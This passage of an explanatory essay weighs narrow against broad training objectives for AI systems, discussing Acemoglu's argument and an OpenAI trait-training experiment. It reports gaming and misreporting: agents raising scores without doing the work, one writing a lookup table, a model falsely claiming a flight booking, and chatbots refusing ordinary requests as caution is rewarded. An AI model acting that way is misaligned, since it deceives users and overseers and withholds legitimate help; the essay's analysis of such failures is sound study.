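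Goblins spread beyond ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, and misconduct spread beyond coding tests in some models, which gives his diagnosis some support. Confining a model to one kind of work would not prevent such changes, but it would give them fewer chances to do harm. In OpenAI's trait experiment, however, training on health conversations alone improved behaviour in unrelated areas, so narrow training can evidently spread good habits as well as bad ones, depending on what it rewards.

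His remedy is less convincing for problems that arise within a single domain. The legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward*, Wahi's prompt optimiser and the SpecBench agent that wrote a lookup table all had specialised tasks, and in each case the score rose without a matching improvement in the work.

Simplicity can also make a metric easier to game. A thumbs-up is a simple metric, and a model can earn one by falsely reporting that it booked a flight. The airline's record of the booking is just as simple but much harder to fake. For Acemoglu's purpose, the score needs to be hard to raise without doing the work, and a narrow task helps when it comes with a reliable record of the result.

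The task's boundaries also have to include its effects. Restocking onions was a clearly defined job with its own metric, but the metric left out the costs to the rest of the wholesaler's business.

### Choosing how wide to go

Users' requests do not always stay within one domain. In an example from the OpenAI paper, a user says they are stopping a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, and asks only for calming films. The comparison model recommends films. The trait-trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to get medical advice about reducing the dose safely, and then suggests films. If developers built a tool only to recommend films and scored it only on that task, the scoring would not reward such a warning.

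For a booking assistant, Acemoglu's approach is probably the better starting point. The job has clear limits, and the airline's records show whether the assistant did it. The developers could reward completed bookings and set a minimum standard for honesty about failures, which is easier to define and check than 15 general traits.

A general chatbot cannot avoid wider objectives so easily, because its users bring it medical, legal and personal problems, often in the same conversation. Training on rubrics and traits is the more promising approach there, but its drawbacks are harder to see. If a company rewards caution, its safety scores may keep improving while the chatbot refuses more and more reasonable requests. To notice this, the company has to track how often the chatbot refuses ordinary requests and have people read a sample of those refusals.
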